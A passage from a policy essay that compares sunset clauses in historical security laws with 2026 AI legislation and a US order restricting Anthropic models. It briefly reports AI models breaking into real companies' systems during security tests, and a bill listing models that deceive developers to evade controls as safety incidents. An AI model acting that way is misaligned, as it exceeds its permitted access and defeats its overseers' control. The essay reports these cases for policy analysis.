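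In the earlier worked example, the law was 60% likely to be well aimed, and the catch rate had to exceed the chance of repeal plus 1.5 times the accidental-lapse rate. With an American lapse rate of 0.17 and no chance of repeal, the threshold is about 0.25, so a catch rate of 0.3 is slightly above it. A 10% chance of repeal raises the threshold to about 0.35, and the clause fails the test. If the law is only 40% likely to be well aimed, which may be realistic for one that legislators rushed through after an attack, the threshold is about 0.21 even with that chance of repeal, and the clause passes.

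The chance of repeal matters because permanent security laws are sometimes cut back too. British police used a permanent power to stop and search people without suspicion more than 250,000 times in the year to March 2009. Parliament repealed it after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it. Anderson lists this among five reforms between 2010 and 2012. Another cut the limit on detention before charge from 28 days to 14. The 28-day limit needed annual renewal, and the government let it lapse in January 2011. Powers with and without an expiry date were cut back within about two years, which suggests that the change of government mattered more than the sunset clause.

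### When renewals narrowed a power

In five cases a power's excesses were already on record before the vote.

| Power | What legislators knew before the vote | What happened at the next vote |
|---|---|---|
| British exclusion orders | The official reviewer advised abolition in 1987 | Parliament kept them, and dropped them only in 1998 |
| Detention for up to seven days without a judge's approval | The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain in 1988 | Parliament kept the power until the permanent Act of 2000 brought in judges |
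| Indefinite detention of foreign suspects | The Law Lords ruled against it in December 2004 | The government let it lapse in March 2005 and brought in control orders |
| Bulk collection of American phone records | Snowden's leak in 2013 and an appeals court ruling in May 2015 | Congress ended it in June 2015 |
| FBI searches of Section 702 data | Court opinions released in 2023 | Congress tightened the rules in 2024 but refused a warrant requirement |

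Legislators or ministers acted at the next vote in three of the five cases, at least in part. Five hand-picked cases cannot show how often this happens, but in these cases a critical report or court ruling had much less effect when the government had a majority and a way to avoid acting on it. Colville's report gave MPs a clear reason to end exclusion orders, but ministers disagreed with it. After the ruling of 1988, the government formally opted out of the part of the Convention it had breached. Statewatch's *PTA debate* (1991) records that the Commons then renewed the whole Act in 1991 by 303 votes to 138.

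Reports were more effective at adding safeguards than at removing powers. Ministers accepted Shackleton's statistics and time limits but ignored his advice to let one offence lapse. Courts were most effective when the deadline was close. The rulings of December 2004 and May 2015 came within about three months of an expiry date, and in both cases the government needed legislators to act to keep the power. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes a ruling of December 2024 that FBI searches for Americans required a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. Congress had still not adopted a warrant rule by the next expiry date, 16 months later.

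A leak mattered most where the government had kept its use of a law secret, as with section 215. The Reichstag knew about the expulsions without a leak, which may be one reason its debates changed so little. Most deputies had already decided to tolerate the expulsions.

Elections did at least as much as any of these. Britain dropped exclusion orders after the 1997 election and control orders after the 2010 election, and supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the winners of the 2026 midterms took their seats. Politicians already understood this in 1798, when the party of President John Adams made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government. As Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* notes, the law expired on the last day of his presidency, so his successor could not use it against Adams's own party.

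## AI laws and bills that carry an expiry date

In British and American security laws, the clauses that expired gave powers to police and intelligence agencies, so a lapse usually left people freer. Lawmakers have put expiry dates on a wider range of AI provisions. Some are safeguards. Others stop American states from regulating, so their lapse can mean more regulation.

### What a lapse does

An expiry date in an AI law may end a restriction on companies or users, a government power, an agency's legal mandate, or a provision that shields companies from regulation. The main example of such a shield is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A preempted state law usually stays on the books, but the state cannot enforce it. A state that has not repealed its law can enforce it again when preemption expires.

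| What expires | Example | What happens if legislators do nothing | Who needs a majority for renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restriction on developers or users | California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras | Police may use the technology | People who want the protection |
| A government power | France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance | Police must stop using the software | The government |
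| An agency's mandate | The legal basis of an AI testing centre | The centre depends on the executive's goodwill | The agency and its allies |
| A shield against regulation | Federal preemption of state AI laws | State rules return | Companies that want one national rule |

If a federal law that shields companies from state AI laws has an expiry date, delay hurts the companies, because they have to persuade Congress to renew it. A single hostile committee chairman can bring the state laws back by not acting on the renewal. Critics of expiry dates fear the opposite case, in which companies end a safeguard by delaying its renewal.

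### The Great American AI Act's three-year limits

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It mainly set duties for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. They would also have to hire licensed outside auditors, called independent verification organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests advanced models, would license the auditors and be established in law.

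In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to the sponsors' summary, the preemption "Sunsets three years post-enactment." DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that Congress could reauthorise it, and that the sections on transparency and audits would also end after three years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the same limit applied to the CAISI provisions and to a duty to give maintainers of important open-source software access to AI models. Whistleblower protection had no expiry date, which made sense because an employee who reports a violation in the third year may need protection in the fourth.

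One House member who backed the draft praised it for ensuring that "Congress remains engaged" as the technology evolves, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. Cato disagreed about the three-year limits. It broadly liked the draft, partly because it would replace unpredictable government action with known rules, but objected that the new system would start to unwind almost as soon as it was working. Companies and auditors would have to build it without knowing whether it would last.

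The timetable supports Cato's worry. Auditors would report twice a year, at about 12, 18, 24 and 30 months after enactment. If Congress debated renewal in the last six months of the term, it would have four rounds of reports at most. If it started as early as Bismarck did in 1880, about 13 months before the law expired, it would have two. Both counts assume that CAISI would license enough auditors within a year. Two rounds might reveal a badly designed form or a useless test, but they could hardly show whether audits prevent rare disasters.

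The sponsors set different time limits for different parts of the draft. It would have extended the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law to 2035, but authorised CAISI's budget of $100 million a year only for 2027 to 2029. It would also have let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale, which might help it recruit them despite the short term.

### Why it matters that the shield and the duties expire together

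The draft set the same expiry date for the preemption that protected AI companies and for the companies' new duties. If the companies asked Congress for more years of preemption, supporters of the audits could refuse unless the audits continued too. If only the duties had an expiry date, companies could have let them lapse and kept the preemption.

If the federal duties and the preemption of state laws had both lapsed, safety advocates could still have relied on state laws, which the states could have enforced again. DLA Piper lists frontier-developer laws in California and New York, and a similar Illinois law that the governor was expected to sign, among those the draft could have preempted. Of the three, only the Illinois law requires outside audits. Cato notes that large companies often apply one state's rules nationwide, so the state laws might have been a fairly strong fallback.

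Congress could separate the two parts of this bargain at renewal, or extend both with a series of stopgaps, as it did with the information-sharing law. The states would also lose three years of adapting their rules to newer models, so their laws might be out of date when they took effect again.

The preemption was much broader than the federal duties that replaced the state laws. It covered state laws on the development of any AI model, while the new federal audits applied only to large frontier developers. DLA Piper reports that the stated purpose of preemption was to let the federal government establish testing and oversight frameworks. The text overreached that purpose because it would also have preempted state laws on the development of small models, which no federal framework covered.

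Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it do more harm than good as written. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The time limit did not reassure the draft's main critics, who objected to what it would do during the three years.

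An earlier attempt at a temporary shield fared worse. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that in June 2025 senators were trying to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation by tying it to federal broadband money. Supporters later offered to cut the term to five years, but the deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. A shorter term won over very few people who objected to the substance, as with Gneist's mild anti-socialist bill of May 1878.

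### How the FRONTIER Act dropped the date

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's central part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the time, notes that this took only seven weeks. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) contains no expiry date for the act or for its preemption of state law.

The sponsors had narrowed developers' protection from state law and made it permanent. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas tied to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report. They could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how people use AI, and enforce general laws that do not target developers.

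| Version | State laws preempted | How long | What it would take to end the preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft | Laws that specifically regulate the development of any AI model | Three years | Congress does nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk | No limit | A new federal law |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | No stronger state laws | Not applicable | Not applicable |

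A state legislator might reasonably prefer either of the first two versions. The June draft would have stopped more state laws than the July bill, but only for three years. Under the July bill, Congress could have restored the states' powers only by passing a law that the president signed or by overriding a veto. Bismarck wanted a harsh law for a short time in 1878, whereas the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act accepted a weaker law that would last longer.

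The July text still left a gap because its preemption covered anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while its federal duties applied only to companies that had used more than 10^26 computing operations to train one. The heavier duties applied only to companies with large revenues and AI spending. A state could not have required a smaller developer to disclose its catastrophic risks, even though no federal rule would have required it either. It was also unclear whether a court would apply the word "new" to state laws already in force.

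Other changes were more precise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had noted that the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk, unlike the state laws, did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and that its list of safety incidents left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls. The July bill changed both. The sponsors altered more of the text in seven weeks of drafting than the Reichstag did in four renewals, though the Reichstag faced a government that refused any amendment.

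The July bill had review clauses instead of an expiry date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the rules for developers' safety plans at least once a year, and the thresholds for who counts as a frontier developer at least every two years. The threshold review partly answers Dickinson and Frazier's complaint that a computing threshold meant for a handful of models soon covers many. But the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds and not lower them, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

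The bill also required annual reports on safety incidents and on the market for auditors. None of these reports had to assess whether the audits had made AI safer, which legislators would most want to know if the law ever came up for renewal.

### Orders that expire unless the Secretary renews them

The FRONTIER Act put short time limits on one power, the Commerce Secretary's authority to order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a frontier model. The Secretary could give this order after concluding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that broke the order risked a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke it wilfully risked up to ten years in prison.

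The Secretary would start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal would need a new written finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal".

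To keep a model off the market for a full year, the Secretary would have to issue a provisional order and a final order, and then renew the final order three times. The Secretary would have to justify the order in writing four times, and the company could challenge each of these decisions in a federal court in Washington. Under Germany's minor state of siege, one decision was enough for a year, and no court reviewed it.

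Congress would have had roughly the same role as the Reichstag. Its committees would receive a copy of each order within three days and a general report twice a year, but Congress could cancel an order only by passing a law. The expiry dates would make the Secretary reconsider the orders, but renewing them would not require a majority vote. The courts are a better check here than the expiry dates, with one exception. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company could be shut down for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence.

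The same section dealt with the problem that arose when the old export control law lapsed and presidents used emergency powers instead. It made these orders the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the government had used an export control directive to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models. The company could not separate its users quickly, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could not have justified such a directive by the danger of catastrophe, though it could perhaps have given another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

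If a clause like this expired, it would free the government rather than the companies, as the lapse of the export control law did. Opponents of AI regulation who want an expiry date on every new power should exempt this kind of clause.

### Longer terms and newer bills

Two Senate bills of September 2025 had longer terms. One, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to an Energy Department testing programme before release. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would also give the department about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. In 1888 the National Liberals had hoped the government would use the Anti-Socialist Law's last extension to write a replacement, but they did not put that requirement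 in the law.

The SANDBOX Act, from the Republican Ted Cruz, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules that stood in their way. A waiver would last two years, and officials could renew it for up to ten years in total. The programme would end after twelve years, and a lapse would bring the federal rules back. But Congress would vote only on the programme, perhaps once in twelve years, while officials would decide on waivers for particular companies. By the time of that vote, some companies would have worked without a given rule for a decade and would probably describe its return as a new burden.

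By early December 2026 the leading House and Senate proposals had moved away from preemption. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards and which Obernolte has not formally joined.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
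- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

None of the three preempts stronger state laws, so the sponsors no longer needed to promise the states that they would get their powers back.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act point to due process as the protection for companies, and have not presented an expiry date as one of the bill's safeguards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes" and as a floor that states may exceed. This leaves a great deal to the discretion of the officials who adapt it, given that the bill could limit the growth of a whole industry's technology.

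A short term would suit this bill poorly because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. With a three-year expiry date, they would operate for 18 months before lapsing, and Congress would have to debate renewal even sooner. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, so an expiry date on that power alone would give Congress much more experience to judge by.

### Utah and California

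Very few AI laws have reached an expiry date. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was set to expire after one year. It required people in licensed occupations, such as doctors, to disclose prominently when clients were dealing with generative AI, while other businesses had to disclose it only if asked. The act also created a state office for AI policy, which could give companies temporary relief from state rules while they tested products.

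In the spring of 2025 the legislature moved the expiry date to July 2027, so the office kept its mandate. In a separate bill it narrowed the disclosure duty. Professionals now had to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data or significant medical, legal or financial advice. Other businesses had to disclose it only when a consumer clearly asked.

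Legislators revised a new rule after seeing how it fitted ordinary business, which looks like the review that supporters of expiry dates promise. But they had less than a year of experience to go on, and because they meet every year, they could have narrowed a permanent act just as easily. The expiry date made only one bill necessary, the one that moved the date.

A California law banned police from using face recognition with body cameras, starting in January 2020. During the debate over the bill, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of the state's 120 legislators through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 26 of them with people in a database of arrest photographs. Police groups opposed the ban, and amendments cut its term to three years.

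In 2022 Senator Steven Bradford's bill to make the ban permanent failed on the floor of the state Senate, and the ban expired on 1 January 2023. A 2023 bill to restore it did not become law either. The police groups had lost in 2019, but because the ban had an expiry date, in 2022 they only needed the legislature not to renew it.

The Senate did vote, so delay alone does not explain the outcome. Some senators may have thought the software had improved, or that crime had become a more urgent concern. The immediate effect was probably small, because Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, had decided in 2019 not to put face matching on them. Californians then depended on Axon's policy, which it could change without a vote.

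### Italy and France

In December 2021, Italy's parliament suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places until it passed a law on the subject, or until the end of 2023 at the latest. The moratorium applied to public authorities and private companies. It exempted crime-fighting, though the police generally needed approval from the data protection authority.

Parliament had not passed that law by 2023, so it moved the date to the end of 2025 in a decree that also dealt with public bodies and other deadlines. The extension kept both the protection for people in shops and streets and the exemption for the police. Critics such as Kysar might not have expected a renewal to preserve a safeguard, but this one involved little review of the rule. The temporary rule had made the permanent one less urgent, much as emergency powers did for American export controls.

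France came closest to a real trial. A law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, let the police and transport operators use software that searches camera footage for eight kinds of event, such as abandoned objects, fires or overly dense crowds. The law ruled out face recognition. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025, and an independent committee had to evaluate it before then.

The committee found that the software worked quite well for some tasks, such as spotting people who entered a closed area, and poorly or unevenly for others, including detecting abandoned objects. Parliament could have used this evidence to keep some uses and drop the rest. But the Paris police chief had called for an extension in September 2024, before the committee reported, and the government soon wanted one too.

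Parliament voted to extend the trial into 2027 by adding a clause to a law on security in public transport. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French laws, struck out the clause because it had too little to do with the original bill. It did not rule on whether the surveillance was justified. The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

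The French legislators had a fixed expiry date and an independent evaluation, and they still voted for the extension the government wanted. The Council struck it out on procedural grounds. Without the expiry date, there would have been no extension to strike out, and the software would have kept running. As in Germany in 1890, the date mattered because renewal failed for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

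### The EU's reviews and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has no general expiry date. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others as high-risk, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission must consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing, and must report on the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

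The act does set a five-year term, starting in August 2024, for the Commission's power to amend some of the details itself, including the list of high-risk uses. The power then continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects, so critics must find a majority to end it.

The important deadline was 2 August 2026, when the EU's duties for most high-risk AI systems were due to start. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law came into force on 27 July. It postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

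A starting date puts pressure on the opponents of a restriction. If the EU had done nothing, the duties in its AI Act would have begun, so the companies and governments that wanted more time had to get a new law passed before then. They succeeded, and lawmakers also used the new law to ban AI apps that make fake nude images. The deadline thus pushed the EU to amend the act without putting all of it at risk.

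But the lawmakers had no evidence about how the high-risk rules worked in practice, because nobody had yet had to follow them. They had learned only that companies and standards bodies were not ready. Because of the postponement, the Commission will have at most 20 months of experience with these duties when it reports in August 2029. People who expected the rules to protect them in job or loan applications will wait longer, and companies now know that a starting date can be moved.

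## Where AI lawmaking differs from the Reichstag of the 1880s

Few AI laws have reached an expiry date, so anyone predicting a renewal vote on a large one has to rely on older cases such as the Anti-Socialist Law. But in the German votes, a chancellor who did not need parliament's confidence asked it to renew a ban on a small, poor party. Congress would be voting on rules for some of the richest companies in the world, and unlike the Reichstag, it cannot be dissolved.

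### Who bears the restriction

The Social Democrats never held more than 24 of the 397 seats when a renewal came up, but their deputies could tell the Reichstag what the police were doing, as they did about the police agents in 1888. AI companies have no seats, but they can afford lobbyists. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Washington watchdog Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same months (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

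Election spending is much larger now. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races in the 2026 cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

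The money won few races. In the Democratic primary for one New York seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's affiliates then spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign watchers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was.

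A company can affect a renewal without winning elections, because it only has to lobby a few members to delay the vote or ask for changes. A renewal vote on an AI law is therefore more likely to catch a rule that is too hard on companies than the German votes were to catch police overreach, but it is also more likely to weaken a rule that works.

The companies do not all want the same thing. Public First's spending shows that not all the money is against regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that it was. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk supported them, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Still, a company that favours regulation in general can fight a particular clause when it comes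 up for renewal.

Legislators would also find it hard to check the companies' claims. In 1888 Paul Singer could back his charges about police agents with a letter from a Swiss police captain. A senator who doubts a company's claim that an audit rule has achieved nothing has fewer outsiders to ask, because the companies hold most of the evidence about what the rule costs and what it prevents. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the most advanced models could do.

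Some AI rules fall mainly on ordinary users, who have neither lobbyists nor deputies of their own. A company will speak for them when a rule stops it from selling its product, but it has less reason to when a rule makes it monitor them. Anthropic chose to keep the data of customers using its Fable 5 model for 30 days to catch misuse, and said this hurt it with customers. If a law required every developer to do the same, no company would lose customers to a rival that kept less data, so none would have much reason to object at the renewal vote. The vote would then be a weaker check than it was in the 1880s, when an expelled worker at least had August Bebel to speak for him.

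### Who decides when the vote happens

Bismarck chose when to introduce each renewal bill, and in 1884 he won the vote by threatening to dissolve the Reichstag. An American president cannot dissolve Congress, so a member who votes against renewing an AI law keeps their seat until the next scheduled election.

Congress also has many more places where a renewal can get stuck. If a renewal has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each house and then past the president, and a popular one has a 96% chance at each of these five steps, its chance of getting through all five is about 82%. Nearly one popular renewal in five would fail, which is close to the record of the American security laws, which missed 3 of 18 expiry dates. The steps are not independent, since a popular bill tends to do well at all of them, but a small risk at each step can still add up to a large one.

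American leaders have a partial substitute for dissolving the legislature. They can put a renewal into a spending bill that members are afraid to reject, as they did with the cybersecurity information-sharing act. Members then vote on whether to keep the government open, and hardly anyone examines the law being renewed.

In Britain, ministers control most of the House of Commons timetable and usually have a majority. A government that wants to renew an AI rule will therefore almost always get a vote and usually win it. This makes an accidental lapse unlikely, but it also makes the vote a weak check. In Imperial Germany, the chancellor also chose the date of the vote, but he had to assemble a majority each time.

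| | Germany in the 1880s | US Congress | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the renewal to a vote | The chancellor | Committee chairmen and party leaders in two houses | Ministers |
| Pressure on members who might refuse | Dissolution and an election | A renewal inside a bill they dare not reject | Party discipline |
| More likely mistake | Keeping an overbroad law | Losing a law that most members want | Keeping an overbroad law |

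The American obstacles also make bad permanent laws hard to repeal. Members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by October 2026, according to a count that POGO cites, but the Future of Privacy Forum found little movement toward enacting any. A Congress that enacts so little would probably not repeal an overbroad AI law either. The obstacles therefore increase both the value and the risk of a sunset clause.

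### Shocks before a vote

Two attacks on the emperor led to the Anti-Socialist Law, and riots in Belgium helped the government renew it in 1886. Events have also caused alarm about AI. Bullock traces a major shift in the American debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented hacking ability. Over the following months, AI models entered real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's September paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four such cases. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done similar things.

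These incidents are better evidence than the shootings were, since the Social Democrats had no part in the shootings. A model breaking into a company during a test is evidence about the products that an AI law would restrict. Legislators who favored containment rules more strongly after such a case would be learning from it, at least in part.

The alarm could also help renew provisions unrelated to the incident. A failure in a testing laboratory is a reason to regulate how companies test their models. It does not show whether the same law's rules on chatbots or record-keeping are too broad, but members may be afraid to reopen any part of the law.

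AI incidents may also be much more frequent than attacks on an emperor. If serious ones happen at random about once a quarter, the chance of at least one in the six months before a vote is about 86%. If they happen about once every three years, it is about 15%. Frequent incidents would make legislators less willing to narrow a law, but they would also make it harder to argue after a quiet year that a good safeguard is unnecessary.

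So far the American reaction has been much slower than the German one. In 1878 the National Liberals gave way four days after the second shooting. In mid-September 2026, with the summer's incidents in the news, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. That same week, members of both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no legislation to advance. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

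The difference probably has more to do with institutions than with public fear. Bismarck had a bill ready and was prepared to call an election, while Congress had several competing bills and no one who could force a choice between them.

### How quickly the evidence goes stale

In 1888 the police were using largely the same powers against the same party as in 1880, so a complaint from the law's first term was still relevant in its last. Evidence about AI rules becomes outdated faster. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by June the government was restricting a newer version. If Congress reviewed a rule after two years, much of the evidence would concern models that few people still used.

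Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI companies, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He would rather have the government rely on competing private verifiers than write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. That argument supports his own group's proposal, but the problem he describes is real.

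Lawmakers can write definitions that do not go out of date. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, and calls this a moving benchmark. A fixed threshold of computing power goes out of date quickly, but a company can at least work out whether it applies. With a moving benchmark, officials decide who is at the frontier, much as the German police decided what counted as a socialist endeavour. Legislators voting on renewal would then have to find out how officials had used the definition, whereas a vote on a fixed threshold would mainly concern the text.

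Rapid technological change makes a second vote more valuable, even if legislators are less well informed. Suppose that a rule has a 60% chance of being well aimed when it passes, but only a 40% chance by the time of the vote because the technology has changed. With the American accidental-lapse rate of 0.17 and no chance of repeal, the catch rate needed to justify the expiry date falls from about 0.25 to about 0.11. A legislature could reach that with fairly crude methods. Rapid change also makes it easier for companies to call any rule obsolete, whether or not it is.

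### Ways round the legislature

A renewal vote can only check powers that come from the expiring law. In June 2026 the American government took two of the most advanced AI models off the market without any AI statute. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes most of what happened.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement |
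| 12 June | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order |
| 26 June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 after the government relaxed the controls |
| 8 July | Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
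| Early August | The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it |

The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models within hours. The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

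The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

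Rozenshtein thought the government's legal authority was at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expresses more doubt. The Commerce Department cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered every foreign national. The order also treated a chat with a model as an export of the model's technology, although users never see its code or weights. If the Review is right, officials applied the rule more widely than its text allows, which is one of the three kinds of overreach that an expiry date is supposed to expose.

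The American export control law of 2018 has no expiry date, so no renewal vote would have exposed the order issued under it. A German government that declared a minor state of siege had to account for it to the Reichstag, whereas the American order was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists basic facts about the later framework that the public still did not know in October, including which models it covered.

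Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result a de facto licensing system. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, had made much the same criticism by late June, so the criticism does not come only from the administration's opponents. An article in Just Security had argued that courts would immediately block a permit system with no basis in statute. Informal requests make that argument harder to test, because a company that agrees to one has little reason to sue.

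The order lasted less than three weeks and ended long before any renewal vote would have been held. Conner accepts that the government may have had good reason for it. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the truce that brought the models back as fragile. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people bargains from a strong position. A smaller developer might have waited much longer, and its customers would have had only the courts to turn to.

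This difference weakens renewal votes most, because the government could keep making the same demands after Congress let an AI law lapse. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override for any order that restricts a model, whatever law the government uses. Without similar requirements, an expiry date on an AI statute would limit only the more open of the government's two ways of restricting models.

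### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues regard the three leading proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, as serious bills with a similar structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

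The Democrats will then control both houses, and 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI in a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes. Agreeing on a text is also difficult. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the June draft of the Great American AI Act drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

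As with the old export controls, the president has a workable substitute for a statute, which gives him another reason not to hurry. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The Act would also attach rules to that power. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had hoped to require by law.

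### The objection that politics has not changed

These differences may matter less than they seem to, because politicians in both periods respond to frightened voters, watch the next election and use security laws against people they dislike. With an election weeks away, the National Liberals refused to renew the power to expel. American parties are already preparing to fight over AI in 2028. In Transformer articles, Representative Nathaniel Moran advises Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards, and Representative Lori Trahan tells Democrats not to wait until 2028. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic while his department was fighting the company in court, an attitude similar to Bismarck's.

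The objection is largely right about motives. Members of Congress are unlikely to weigh audit reports more calmly than the deputies of 1886 weighed the evidence about expulsions. Fear of blame could lead many members who dislike an AI law to vote to renew it, as it led deputies from the Centre and the Free-minded Party to renew the Anti-Socialist Law.

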